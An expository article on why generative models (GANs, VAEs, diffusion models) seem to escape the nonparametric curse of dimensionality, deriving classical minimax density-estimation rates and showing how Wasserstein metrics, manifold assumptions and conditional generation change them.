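# Why generative models appear to escape the nonparametric curse of dimensionality: minimax results for GANs, diffusion models and VAEs

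## Why learning a high-dimensional distribution should need exponentially many samples

A generative model is a computer program that takes a sample from an unknown probability distribution, such as a collection of photographs, and produces new draws from an approximation to that distribution. The three families that appear most often in the statistical theory are generative adversarial networks (GANs), variational autoencoders (VAEs) and diffusion models. All three train neural networks, and their common idea is to transform noise into new data that match a training set, according to *Statistical Challenges for Deep Generative Models* (Christensen, Oliviero-Durmus and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop at the Oberwolfach mathematics institute. Statisticians call this estimating a distribution from a sample, an old problem with a well-developed theory.

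A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 coordinates. Classical results imply that the number of samples needed to learn an arbitrary smooth distribution to a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. These results appear to rule out image generators, yet such generators work after training on millions of pictures, most of them far larger than 32 by 32.

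Yang (2022), in *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions*, calls this a seeming paradox and states it for the case where we assume only that the distribution lies in a D-dimensional cube. For every estimation method, there is then some distribution on which the error after n samples is of order n^(-1/D) or worse, so an error of ε can require on the order of ε^(-D) samples. Assuming that the distribution is smooth reduces this number, but not nearly enough for images. Christensen and colleagues judged in 2025 that the existing theory was still far from a convincing explanation of why generative models perform so well.

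### Classes of densities and the minimax rate

Here n is the number of samples and D is the ambient dimension, the number of coordinates in each data point. We assume the true distribution has a density p. An estimator is any rule that turns the sample into a guess p̂ at that distribution.

Scoring the guess requires a distance between distributions. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It lies between 0 and 1. When the distributions have densities p and q, it equals half the integral of |p − q|, as Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Density Estimation* explain. A total variation distance of 0.1 is a strong guarantee, because the estimated probability of every event is then within 0.1 of the true probability.

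The Wasserstein-1 distance, or W1, is the least average distance that mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. It can be small even when the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. For example, two distributions that each put all their mass on a single point, with the points 0.001 apart, have a total variation distance of 1 and a W1 distance of 0.001. Similarly, a program that stores its training pictures and outputs one at random stays at total variation distance 1 from any distribution that has a density, however many pictures it stores, but it slowly approaches the true distribution in W1. The best possible rates are faster in W1 than in total variation. The rest of this section uses total variation unless noted.

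Estimating a density is easier when its formula is known except for a few parameters. In this parametric case, McDonald (2017), in *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension*, gives the squared error as D/n. With D = 3,072, and ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 would then take about 307,000 samples, which is a modest collection of images. Nobody has such a formula for photographs. A nonparametric class is a set of densities too rich to describe with any finite list of parameters, restricted only by some general condition. A condition is necessary because, even in one dimension, an adversary who may choose any density can make every estimator perform arbitrarily badly on a finite sample (McDonald, 2017).

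The usual condition is smoothness, measured by a number β. Roughly, a density has smoothness β if it has β bounded derivatives. Hölder's precise definition takes the largest integer k strictly below β and requires every derivative of order k to change by at most L·‖x − y‖^(β − k) between any two points x and y, for some fixed constant L. With β = 1, the density is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance between two points. With β = 2, its gradient is Lipschitz, so the density has no sharp corners. The larger β is, the more closely the density's values at neighbouring points determine its value at a given point.

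The risk of an estimator at p is its expected error, averaged over all the samples of size n that p might produce. Since nobody knows p, one looks at the largest risk over the whole class 𝒫, and then asks how small any estimator can make it:

minimax risk = inf over estimators p̂ of sup over p in 𝒫 of E[distance(p̂, p)].

The minimax rate is the speed at which this quantity falls as n grows. An estimator is minimax optimal if its worst-case risk falls at that speed, often up to a factor of log n. *Minimax Theory* (Lafferty, Liu and Wasserman, 2010) describes the subject as a framework for establishing the best possible performance of a procedure "under given assumptions". The assumptions matter because the rate depends on the class and the distance. Proving a minimax rate requires a lower bound that holds for every estimator and an example of an estimator that attains it. If the estimator's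 risk does not match the bound, one cannot tell whether the bound is too loose or the estimator too poor, as McDonald remarks.

### Deriving the classical rate

The histogram, the simplest estimator, already shows the whole difficulty. If the data lie in the D-dimensional unit cube, the histogram divides it into about h^(-D) cubic bins, each with sides of length h and volume h^D. It estimates the density in each bin as the fraction of the sample that fell there, divided by the bin's volume.

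The histogram's error comes from bias and variance, and narrowing the bins reduces the first but increases the second. The bias arises because the histogram replaces p by its average over a bin. For a Lipschitz density, two points in the same bin have densities that differ by at most L·√D·h, so the bias shrinks with h. The variance arises because a bin receives only about n·h^D of the n samples, and the smaller that count, the more it fluctuates relative to its size from one dataset to the next. The variance of the estimated density is at most a constant times 1/(n·h^D). It grows very quickly in high dimension as the bins narrow, because halving h divides the expected count in a bin by 2^D.

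For densities smoother than Lipschitz the histogram wastes some of the available information, and Balakrishnan (2016), in *Probability and Mathematical Statistics I*, notes that it misses the optimal rate. The standard remedy is a kernel estimator. Rather than fixing the bins in advance, one places a small lump of mass, of width h and shape K, on each data point X_i and adds up the lumps:

p̂(x) = (1/(n·h^D)) · Σ K((x − X_i)/h).

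The variance is still of order 1/(n·h^D), but the bias is smaller. If K is symmetric, the linear term in the Taylor expansion of p around x cancels, because it raises the estimate on one side of x and lowers it by the same amount on the other. With a suitably chosen K, all the terms of order below β cancel, which leaves a bias of order h^β. A box-shaped K works for every β up to 2 (*A Few Interactions Improve Distributed Nonparametric Estimation, Optimally*, 2021). For β above 2, K has to take negative values in places.

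The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so up to constants it is

h^(2β) + 1/(n·h^D).

The first term grows with h and the second shrinks. The best compromise makes them equal, which happens when h^(2β+D) = 1/n, or h = n^(-1/(2β+D)). Putting this back and taking the square root gives

error ≈ h^β = n^(-β/(2β+D)).

This is a bound on the root mean squared error. On a cube of volume 1, the total variation distance is at most half the square root of the integrated squared error, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the same rate holds for total variation. (The kernel needs a correction near the faces of the cube, where part of each lump falls outside.) In one dimension with β = 2, the exponent is 2/5, close to the 1/2 of parametric statistics. As D grows with β fixed, the exponent tends to zero.

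The same balance applies to regression, the problem of learning a function from noisy values. In *The Manifold-Index Model*, Wu and Maggioni (2026) rederive it for regression in two lines and get the same exponent. This matters here because diffusion models learn a distribution by solving a regression problem.

### Why no estimator can do better

A neural network cannot beat the kernel estimator over the full class, and the reason does not depend on how any particular estimator works.

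We start with a density that is flat on the unit cube and divide the cube into about h^(-D) cells of side h. In each cell, we either leave the density alone or add a small ripple, a bump with a matching dip that keeps the total probability the same. A ripple of width h can have a height of at most about h^β, because a taller one would have derivatives too large for the smoothness condition. Making this choice separately in every cell produces 2^(number of cells) different densities, all of them in the class.

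Suppose we want to decide from the sample whether a given cell contains a ripple. About n·h^D sample points fall in that cell, and the ripple changes the density there by a proportion h^β. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two possibilities, which measures how well the sample can distinguish them, is of order n·h^D·h^(2β). If h is small enough that this is below 1, the data look nearly the same with or without the ripple, and any decision rule is wrong in a sizeable fraction of the cells. Each mistake adds about h^β·h^D to the total variation error, which is the height of a ripple times the volume of a cell. Since there are h^(-D) cells, the total error is of order h^β.

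Ripples become undetectable at h^(2β+D) = 1/n, the same equation that determined the best kernel width. The unavoidable error is therefore n^(-β/(2β+D)) up to a constant, which matches the upper bound.

McDonald's full proof starts from a Gaussian density instead of a flat one. With m cells along each axis, he uses a lemma from coding theory to choose at least exp(m^D/8) rippled densities, any two of which differ in at least an eighth of the cells. He then shows that no test can reliably identify the true density among so many. His bound covers the L^p norms with p of 2 or more, which include root mean squared error. *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki, 2023) proves the matching lower bound in total variation.

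If an image has 3,072 pixel values, cutting each axis once in the middle makes 2^3072 cells, or about 10^925. A million images can occupy at most a million of them. The sample contains no information about whether the density ripples in the remaining cells. Only an assumption connecting those cells to the occupied ones could help, and bounded derivatives connect them too weakly.

### The numbers

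If all the constants are 1 and β = 2, the textbook case, an error of 0.1 requires n^(-2/(4+D)) = 0.1, so n = 10^((4+D)/2).

| Dimension D | Samples for an error of 0.1 | Factor in n to halve the error | Error with a million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 5.7 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10^7 | 128 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 10^52 | about 5 × 10^15 | 0.77 |
| 3,072 | 10^1538 | about 10^463 | 0.991 |

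Balakrishnan does the same calculation for Lipschitz densities and finds that a squared error of 0.1 requires 32 samples in one dimension, compared with a million in ten. He tells his students that nonparametric methods "will fail miserably" with hundreds or thousands of features.

In the last row of the table, the best kernel width for a million samples is n^(-1/(2β+D)), or about 0.996 of the side of the whole cube. An average over a window that wide is hardly local, but a narrower window would be empty.

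Additional smoothness helps in principle, because the required sample size, 10^(2 + D/β), falls as β grows. But reducing it to a million for 32 by 32 images would require β = 768, and it is hard to see what could justify assuming that the density of natural images has 768 bounded derivatives.

The figure of 10^1538 depends on setting the constants to 1, so it should not be taken as a forecast. If the error is C·n^(-β/(2β+D)), the required sample size is (C/ε)^((2β+D)/β), which at D = 3,072 is extremely sensitive to C. Doubling C multiplies the required sample size by 10^463, while a C of 0.1 would reduce it to a single sample. Halving the error also multiplies the required sample size by 10^463, whatever the value of C or the starting error.

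The constants also depend on the dimension, and McDonald finds that this dependence multiplies the error by D^(D/(2β+D)). For D = 10 and β = 2 that factor is only about 5, but it raises the required sample size from 10^7 to 10^12. He also finds that the error can still vanish if the dimension grows with the sample size n, but only if it grows slightly slower than log n, which is about 14 when n is a million.

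McDonald's lower bound also has a caveat. It holds only once n exceeds a threshold whose logarithm grows with the square of the dimension. For 3,072 coordinates, that threshold has millions of digits. He attributes it to the proof technique and attaches no importance to its form, which is reasonable, but his theorem, read strictly, does not apply to any collection of images that anyone could assemble. Rates of this kind describe what happens as n grows with D fixed. They make a very strong case that generic smoothness cannot explain how image generators succeed, but they do not prove that a particular error is unattainable at n = 1,000,000.

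Generative models may also fall short of the accuracy that, in theory, requires exponentially many samples. The Carnegie Mellon notes call it "hopeless" to estimate a high-dimensional density precisely, and recommend settling for an estimator that finds the regions where p has most of its mass. A model that omitted kinds of picture making up half of the true distribution could still produce only convincing pictures, but its total variation distance from that distribution would be at least 0.5. Convincing samples are therefore weak evidence of a small total variation error, which may explain part of the paradox. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because finding the regions that hold most of the mass among 10^925 cells is also hard.

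### Three ways of turning a sample into a distribution

GANs, VAEs and diffusion models are estimators, even though they look nothing like a kernel estimator and most of them never give an explicit density. Each one takes n data points and produces a probability distribution, from which it draws its output.

A GAN trains a network g, the generator, to turn random noise Z from a simple known distribution into a synthetic data point g(Z). It also trains a second network, the discriminator, to detect differences between real and synthetic data, and adjusts the generator to make the detected differences as small as possible. The resulting estimate of the data distribution is the distribution of g(Z), called the pushforward of the noise distribution by g.

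A VAE trains two networks. The encoder maps each data point to a region of a simpler space of codes, and the decoder maps codes back to data. They are trained to reconstruct the data faithfully while keeping the codes close to a standard Gaussian distribution. To generate a sample, one draws a code from that Gaussian and passes it through the decoder. The estimate of the data distribution is the distribution of the decoder's random output.

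A diffusion model gradually adds noise to the data until almost only Gaussian noise remains. At each noise level, a network learns the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. The model then uses the learned score to run the process backwards from fresh noise, and the distribution of the resulting points is its estimate of the data distribution.

The lower bound covers every rule for turning n samples into a distribution, including networks of any size trained by any procedure, so no architecture can beat the rate over the whole class of smooth densities. The bound doesn't determine performance on a particular density, so a network may do far better on photographs than on the worst rippled density in the class. If it does, the explanation must involve a property that photographs have and the rippled densities lack.

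### Optimal and still cursed

It follows that calling a generative model minimax optimal is a much weaker claim than saying that its rate does not deteriorate with the number of pixels, though the two are easy to confuse.

Oko and colleagues prove that diffusion models attain the classical minimax rate in total variation, up to logarithmic factors, for densities that fill the whole D-dimensional cube. They also write that these rates "still suffer from the curse of dimensionality", since the exponent depends on D. Minimax optimality compares a method with the best possible method on the same problem, so if every method needs exponentially many samples, an optimal one does too. The kernel estimator is optimal in the same sense, yet people don't use it to generate photographs. This kind of optimality therefore can't explain the advantage of diffusion models over kernel smoothing.

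A rate without D in the exponent requires a smaller class. Wu and Maggioni explain that, because the rate for regression is minimax, no estimator can improve on it uniformly over all smooth functions, only for problems with additional structure. Theorists most often assume that the data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For generators that produce an image in a single pass through a network, Ding and colleagues (2024) derived a rate that suffers from the curse. Their bound improved substantially when they assumed that the data come from a low-dimensional linear subspace with Gaussian noise added. In *Escaping the Curse of Dimensionality in One-Step Flow-Based Generative Models*, Yakovlev (2026) objects that real data do not satisfy that assumption, and replaces the flat subspace with a curved surface.

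A rate with no D in its exponent may still not fully escape the curse. Wu and Maggioni warn that the constant in front of the rate can grow exponentially with D. They count this as part of the curse because the number of samples the bound requires then grows exponentially too.

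## How the error measure and the shape of the data change the best possible rate

The classical rate, n^(-β/(2β+D)), assumes that we measure error in total variation and that the density fills all D dimensions. Changing either assumption changes the best rate any estimator can achieve. A more lenient distance improves the exponent, but the exponent still depends on D unless the distance ignores nearly all detail. If the data lie on a d-dimensional surface, d replaces D.

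### Measuring error with test functions

We can compare two distributions μ and ν through averages. We pick a function f on the data space, for example the brightness of an image, average it under each distribution, and take the difference. An integral probability metric is the largest difference that any function in a chosen class F produces:

d_F(μ, ν) = sup over f in F of |E_μ[f(X)] − E_ν[f(X)]|.

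A larger class gives a stricter metric. If F consists of all functions with values between 0 and 1, the metric is the total variation distance, because F then includes the indicator of every event. If F consists of all functions whose values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between them, the metric is W1. Moving mass changes the average of such a function by at most the mass times the distance moved, so the difference in averages can't exceed W1. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality theorem shows that the largest difference over F equals W1.

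In a GAN the discriminator takes the place of f, which is why Tang and Yang (2022), in *Minimax Rate of Distribution Estimation on Unknown Submanifold under Adversarial Losses*, call these metrics adversarial losses. Their F contains the test functions of smoothness γ, meaning those whose values and derivatives up to order γ stay below 1, in the same Hölder sense as for densities. Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard (2023), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, show that for γ = 1 the metric differs from W1 by at most a factor of 2K + 1 when the data lie in a ball of radius K. As γ falls towards 0, the metric approaches total variation, up to a factor of 2. As γ rises, fewer functions qualify and the metric becomes weaker, although it is still zero only when the two distributions are identical.

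### Why the rate is faster in W1

Niles-Weed and Berthet (2019), in *Minimax estimation of smooth densities in Wasserstein distance*, prove that in three or more dimensions the minimax rate in W1 for densities of smoothness β is

n^(-(β+1)/(2β+D)),

where total variation has β in the numerator instead of β + 1. The additional 1 comes from the distance that misplaced mass has to travel. An estimate that is wrong at scale h has too much mass in one place and too little about h away. Total variation counts the misplaced mass, while W1 multiplies it by h. The bias of a kernel estimator therefore falls from h^β to h^(β+1), and its noise falls from 1/√(n·h^D) to h/√(n·h^D). Since both terms gain the same factor, the best width is still h = n^(-1/(2β+D)), and the error at that width is h^(β+1).

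The same factor appears in the lower bound. The ripples from the previous section become undetectable at the same width as before, but an estimator that gets a ripple wrong misplaces that ripple's mass by a distance of only about h. Divol (2021), in *Measure estimation on manifolds*, describes the gain as estimating the antiderivative of the density rather than the density itself. In one dimension this is literally true, because W1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions.

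Dimensions one and two behave differently because noise is present at every scale, not only at h. At scale r, noise contributes about r^(1−D/2)/√n to the error. When D = 1, the coarsest scale dominates and the error is n^(-1/2). When D is 3 or more, the finest scale dominates. When D = 2, all of the roughly log n scales contribute equally. Niles-Weed and Berthet's upper and lower bounds for D = 2 differed by a logarithmic factor. *Minimax Rates for Conditional Generative Learning under Wasserstein Loss* (Park, Moon and Kim, 2026) has since established the exact rate, √(log n / n), by building a lower bound from ripples of many widths at once.

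The W2 distance uses the root mean square of the distance that mass travels. Niles-Weed and Berthet show that the best W2 rate is worse when the density may come arbitrarily close to zero, since mass may then have to cross an almost empty region. The best W1 rate is not affected in this way.

With test functions of smoothness γ, the factor h becomes h^γ, because a narrow ripple in the density barely changes the average of a function with γ bounded derivatives. The rate is then the slower of n^(-(β+γ)/(2β+D)) and n^(-1/2), which are equal at γ = D/2 for every β. When γ > D/2, the class of test functions is so small that the largest error among their averages shrinks as fast as the error of a single average, and the exponent no longer depends on D, without any assumption about the data.

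Measuring error with very smooth test functions is a poor way to escape the curse. For 32 by 32 images, the test functions need 1,536 bounded derivatives. Up to constants, the resulting metric multiplies the size of a ripple half as wide as the cube by 2^(-1536), so two distributions could be extremely close under this metric yet differ in almost every respect that matters in a picture. A dimension-free rate therefore means little unless we know which metric it uses.

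### What the raw sample achieves on its own

The simplest estimate of a distribution is the empirical distribution, which puts mass 1/n on each of the n data points. The picture-storing program from the previous section produces this distribution, so it is a useful baseline for any generator.

*Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) recounts Dudley's result from the 1960s that the W1 error of the empirical distribution is of order n^(-1/D) when the data have a density on a bounded region and D is above 2. To prove the lower bound, we place a ball of radius r around each of the n points. The balls have total volume of order n·r^D, so if r is a small multiple of n^(-1/D), they miss at least half of the mass, and that mass must travel at least r. The proof doesn't use the randomness of the sample, so the bound holds for every distribution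 on n points, even if the points are chosen with full knowledge of the true distribution. Weed and Bach call it rather surprising that random points so often match this bound up to a constant.

A smoother density doesn't make the empirical distribution more accurate. The uniform density on the cube has infinitely many derivatives, but the gaps between the sample points are as wide as for any other density. A smooth estimator fills these gaps. The table gives the sample size needed for an error of 0.1, again with β = 2 and all constants set to 1.

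| Dimension | Total variation, smooth estimator | W1, smooth estimator | W1, raw sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,200 | 215 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10^7 | 46,000 | 10^10 |
| 100 | 10^52 | 5 × 10^34 | 10^100 |
| 3,072 | 10^1538 | 10^1025 | 10^3072 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because total variation is a probability and W1 is a length. The diagonal of the unit cube is about 55 when D = 3,072, so a W1 error of 0.1 is stricter there than in three dimensions. The last row is infeasible whichever column is used.

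As the test functions become smoother (larger γ), the gap between the raw sample and the smooth estimator closes. Tang and Yang's bounds imply that the raw sample's error is n^(-γ/D) or n^(-1/2), whichever is slower, up to logarithmic factors. Once γ reaches D/2, a program that only reproduces its training images attains the best possible rate, so convergence rates in such a metric can't be used to tell learning from memorising.

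The raw sample adapts to data that occupy few dimensions. Weed and Bach make this precise by counting the balls of diameter ε needed to cover the data. For a d-dimensional surface, this number grows like ε^(-d), so its logarithm divided by log(1/ε) tends to d. They apply the same count to a distribution but let the balls miss a small share of the mass. For W1, their upper Wasserstein dimension is the infimum of the values s above 2 for which, as ε shrinks, about ε^(-s) balls cover all but ε^(s/(s−2)) of the mass. The expected W1 error of the raw sample is then at most of order n^(-1/s) for every s above this dimension. A similar lower dimension gives a lower bound. Both dimensions equal d when the data have a density on a compact smooth d-dimensional surface with d above 2.

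The proof of the upper bound shows why the rate does not depend on D. It divides the space into cells of width r, then into finer and finer cells. If N(r) cells contain data, the sample puts a total mass of at most about √(N(r)/n) in the wrong cells, and correcting this means moving that mass a distance of about r. Empty cells contribute nothing, so the D-dimensional space around the surface does not affect the bound. With N(r) = r^(-d), the finest useful scale is r = n^(-1/d), which is also the size of the error.

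Real data are unlikely to lie exactly on a surface. Weed and Bach show that if the data lie within a distance ε of a d-dimensional set, the raw sample still converges at the fast rate, n^(-1/d), until n reaches about (3ε)^(-d). This holds even if the distribution has a density in the full D-dimensional space, where the rate must eventually slow to n^(-1/D). With d = 10 and ε equal to a thousandth of the diameter of the data space, the fast rate lasts until about 10^25 samples. So for any realistic dataset, being near a surface can be as good as being on it in this metric. However, the constant in the bound is about 54 for d = 10, so the bound is trivial until n exceeds 54^10, or about 2 × 10^17. The result describes the exponent well, but it gives no useful error guarantee for a million images.

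These results assume bounded data. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett, 2026) extends the Wasserstein dimension to unbounded and heavy-tailed distributions, assuming only that some moment is finite. The analysis does not require a smooth surface or a smooth density, but the resulting rate, like that of the raw sample, does not improve with smoothness.

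### Smooth densities on an unknown surface

An estimator that exploits both low dimension and smoothness should do better than the raw sample. Tang and Yang determine how much better. They assume that the data lie exactly on a compact d-dimensional surface without a boundary, that nobody has told the statistician where the surface is, and that the data have a density of smoothness β relative to area on the surface (or its d-dimensional analogue). The density must stay above some positive constant. For γ of at least 1, the minimax rate is, up to logarithmic factors,

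n^(-(β+γ)/(2β+d)) or n^(-1/2), whichever is slower.

This is the rate for a density on a d-dimensional cube, and D has gone from the exponent. Two separate facts account for this.

The density is defined on a d-dimensional surface. About h^(-d) balls of radius h cover this surface, so each contains about n·h^d sample points instead of n·h^D. The rest of the bias and noise calculation is unchanged. The test functions are defined on the whole D-dimensional space, but only their values near the surface affect the averages.

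Finding the surface is also easier than estimating the density on it. The sample points lie exactly on the surface, with gaps of about n^(-1/d) between neighbours. If the surface has s bounded derivatives, a polynomial patch through neighbouring points misses it by about the gap raised to the power s, or n^(-s/d). With s = 2, for example, the error of a flat patch is proportional to the square of its width. There is no noise to average out, so the exponent has no 2β in its denominator. In Tang and Yang's full formula this error contributes a third term, n^(-γs/d), which is never the slowest of the three if γ is at least 1 and s is at least β + 1. Divol proves that, for W1, knowing the surface in advance would not improve the exponent.

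The condition s ≥ β + 1 is hard to avoid. We describe a density on a curved surface in local coordinates, and changing coordinates multiplies the density by a factor that depends on the first derivatives of the coordinate change. If the surface has s derivatives, this factor has only s − 1, so it makes no sense to speak of a density with more than s − 1 derivatives.

Divol's constants don't depend on D either, so the concern from the previous section that Wu and Maggioni's constant could still hide the curse doesn't apply here. The constants do depend on the surface's geometry, particularly its reach, which is the largest distance r such that every point within r of the surface has a unique nearest point on it. If the surface bends sharply or nearly touches itself, the reach is small and the theorem is weak at realistic sample sizes.

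The surface helps less as d grows. In the table's W1 column, an error of 0.1 requires 46,000 samples at d = 10 and 2 × 10^11 at d = 30, compared with 10^1025 at D = 3,072.

### Why total variation fails on a surface

If an estimator gets the surface's location even slightly wrong, the estimated and true distributions can put all their mass on sets that don't overlap. Their total variation distance is then 1, as with the two nearby points in the previous section.

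More data doesn't solve this problem, because some fixed proportion of the surface always lies in gaps of width about n^(-1/d) that contain no sample points. Inside each gap, an adversary can shift the surface sideways by up to about n^(-s/d) without violating its smoothness, and the sample can't be used to tell which gaps have been altered. Every estimator therefore misplaces a fixed share of the mass. Total variation counts all of that share as error, however small the shift, while W1 weights it by the tiny distance it has moved. Tang and Yang prove that no estimator is consistent in total variation over this class, meaning that its worst-case error doesn't tend to zero, and Divol extends the result to the Hellinger distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

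This limits how one can combine theorems. Oko and colleagues' result that diffusion models are minimax optimal in total variation assumes a density that fills the cube, so one can't simply replace D with d.

Noise of a fixed size makes the surface much harder to recover. Suppose each data point is a point on the surface plus Gaussian noise in all D directions. Tang and Yang cite a proof by Genovese and colleagues that the error in estimating the clean surface then falls no faster than 1/log n. If the constants are 1, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 22,000 samples, and reaching 0.01 takes about 10^43. Tang and Yang avoid this by assuming no noise, or noise that shrinks as the sample grows. Divol allows small bounded noise perpendicular to the surface and adds its size to the error. If we only want to learn the noisy distribution, we don't have to remove the noise, and Weed and Bach's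 result for data near a surface still applies.

### Estimators that reach the rate

Divol reaches the rate with a kernel estimator that works on an estimated surface. It has three steps:

1. Around each data point, fit a d-dimensional polynomial patch to the neighbours within about (log n / n)^(1/d).
2. Select well-spread data points and blend their patches into one estimate of the surface and of area on it.
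3. Smooth the sample along this surface with a kernel of width n^(-1/(2β+d)).

The smoothing has to follow the surface, because Gaussian noise of size σ in every coordinate moves a point by about σ√D, mostly off the surface. Lee and Luo (2026), in *Wasserstein Bounds for Ambient and Latent Smoothing on Data Manifolds*, compare smoothing along the surface with smoothing in the surrounding space for a fixed sample. A little smoothing along the surface reduces the squared W2 error (with distances measured along the surface), while noise in the surrounding space adds (D − d)σ² to their bound. The noise level that minimises the main terms of that bound is inversely proportional to D, and so is the improvement. They compare upper bounds rather than the errors themselves, but the geometric reason is convincing.

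Tang and Yang's construction looks more like a modern generative model. They cover the space with balls and use half of the sample to fit, in each ball, an encoder that maps data to d coordinates and a decoder that maps them back. They use the other half to estimate the average of every test function. They take the coarse part of the average directly from the data and the fine part from a smoothed density in the d coordinates, and correct for the decoder's reconstruction error. Finally, they choose the mixture of local generators whose averages best match these estimates. They need a mixture because a single smooth, invertible set of coordinates can't cover even a sphere. If the true distribution is among the candidate mixtures, the final error is at most twice the worst error in the estimated averages. A version of the estimator also works without knowing d, β or s.

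Neither estimator could realistically compete with a neural network. Tang and Yang's optimises over all functions of a given smoothness, and Stéphanovitch and colleagues call it "purely theoretical". The initial cover also needs a number of balls that grows exponentially with D, although only those containing enough data are used.

Divol maintains that a computer can find the local patches in his method efficiently, whereas Stéphanovitch and colleagues think this takes too much computation in high dimensions. A rough count supports Stéphanovitch and colleagues in the case of images. With d = 30, a quadratic patch has 465 second-order coefficients for each of the 3,072 pixel values, or about 1.4 million, and it needs several hundred neighbours close enough for the quadratic approximation to hold. The method may well be practical when d is low and D is moderate.

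*Integral Probability Metrics on submanifolds* (2024) gives a much simpler construction than Tang and Yang's. It attains the optimal rate for all γ ≥ 1 simultaneously, whereas theirs requires fixing γ in advance. The result doesn't show that ordinary training attains this rate. To address the problem of computation, Stéphanovitch and colleagues use a Wasserstein GAN, which they prove attains the same rate up to logarithmic factors.

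### Smoothness that grows with the dimension

Even if the data don't lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the exponent can also stay away from zero if the smoothness β grows in proportion to the dimension D. Setting β = cD in the W1 rate gives an exponent of (cD + 1)/(2cD + D), which tends to c/(2c + 1) as D grows. With c = 1 this limit is 1/3, so the error falls at about n^(-1/3) whether D is a thousand or a million. Niles-Weed and Berthet leave to future work how their constants depend on D, so we can't tell from the exponent alone how many samples are needed.

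Assuming a very smooth density is in effect another structural assumption, and a severe one for images. With constants of 1 and D = 3,072, reaching a W1 error of 0.1 with a million samples would require a smoothness β of about 767, almost the same as the 768 required for total variation. On a surface with d = 30, the same calculation gives β = 6. Smoothness therefore helps much more when combined with low dimension than it does alone, though a density with six derivatives also requires a surface with seven derivatives.

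### Generating data under a condition

Many generators produce an output for a given input, such as an image for a caption. The task is to learn a family of distributions, one for each value x of the input, or covariate. Park and colleagues derive the minimax rates in W1 for covariates with d_x coordinates and outputs whose densities fill a d_y-dimensional cube. They assume the output distribution changes gradually with the input, so that two inputs at distance t have output distributions within a constant times t^α of each other, for some α between 0 and 1.

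Since few training examples share exactly the same input, an estimator has to pool examples from a neighbourhood of width h. Pooling introduces a bias of order h^α and leaves about n·h^(d_x) examples, from which the best W1 error for a single distribution is (n·h^(d_x))^(-(β+1)/(2β+d_y)) if d_y is above 2. Balancing the two gives a rate of n^(-1/κ), where

κ = 2 + d_x/α + (d_y − 2)/(β + 1).

The output dimension d_y and the input dimension d_x separately increase the sample size needed. A smoother output density reduces the effect of d_y but not that of d_x, and each input coordinate adds at least 1 to κ. With constants set to 1, reaching an error of ε takes ε^(-κ) examples, so at ε = 0.1 and α = 1 each additional input coordinate multiplies the sample size by ten. With ten output dimensions and β = 2, the sample size rises from 46,000 with no input coordinates to about 5 × 10^9 with five.

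The bound covers every conditional generator, since each one is in effect an estimate of the conditional distributions. It also holds for any distribution of the inputs, including discrete or very uneven ones. Rare inputs matter only if we penalise large errors heavily. An input with probability 1/n has a fair chance of being absent from the training set, and the generator may then be badly wrong on it. This adds a term of order 1/n to the risk. The term is negligible for the average W1 error, but it dominates if we average a power of the error higher than κ.

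## Generative adversarial networks

Training a GAN amounts to minimising an integral probability metric, and the discriminators determine which metric it is. Let μ be the true distribution, 𝒢 the class of generators and 𝒟 the class of discriminators. In the version that most theorems treat, a discriminator f assigns a real number to every data point, and the objective is

min over g in 𝒢 of max over f in 𝒟 of E[f(X)] − E[f(g(Z))],

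where X comes from μ and Z is noise. For a fixed generator, the maximum is the metric d_𝒟 between μ and the distribution of g(Z), provided 𝒟 contains −f whenever it contains f. If 𝒟 held all the test functions that define W1, the metric would be W1 itself, hence the name Wasserstein GAN.

Because μ is unknown, E[f(X)] cannot be computed, so training replaces it with the average of f over the n data points. An exactly trained GAN therefore finds the generator whose output distribution is closest to the empirical distribution. But the goal is to approximate μ, and a generator that matched the empirical distribution perfectly would only reproduce the training data. Whether a GAN does better than that depends on how much detail its discriminators can detect.

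### Where the error comes from

Suppose we judge the result in a metric d that is at least as strict as d_𝒟, for example W1. The error has three sources:

- **Generator error**, Δ_𝒢, is the distance from μ to the closest distribution that any generator in 𝒢 can produce.
- **Discriminator error**, Δ_𝒟, is the largest amount by which d_𝒟 understates d when we compare μ with the output of a generator in 𝒢.
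- **Sampling error** is d_𝒟(μ_n, μ), where μ_n is the empirical distribution.

Let μ̂ be the output distribution of the trained generator, and μ_g that of the best generator in 𝒢. By the definition of Δ_𝒟, d(μ̂, μ) is at most d_𝒟(μ̂, μ) + Δ_𝒟. By the triangle inequality, d_𝒟(μ̂, μ) is at most d_𝒟(μ̂, μ_n) plus the sampling error. Training chose μ̂ to be at least as close to the sample as μ_g, and μ_g lies within Δ_𝒢 plus the sampling error of the sample. Adding these up gives

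d(μ̂, μ) ≤ Δ_𝒢 + Δ_𝒟 + 2·d_𝒟(μ_n, μ).

If the optimiser stops at a value ε above the minimum, we add ε to the error bound. *Rates of convergence for nonparametric estimation of singular distributions* (Chae, 2022) proves a bound of this kind that includes the optimisation error, while Stéphanovitch and colleagues assume exact minimisation.

Enlarging 𝒟 reduces the discriminator error but increases the sampling error. If 𝒟 contains all the functions that define W1, the discriminator error is zero and the sampling error is the W1 distance between the raw sample and μ. Weed and Bach showed that this distance is of order n^(-1/d) for data on a d-dimensional surface with d above 2. With a large enough generator class, the GAN's error is then also of order n^(-1/d). This rate requires no smoothness and does not involve the ambient dimension D. In *Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Niu and colleagues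 (2025) prove nearly the same rate, n^(-1/(d+δ)) for any δ > 0, for generators built from ReLU networks.

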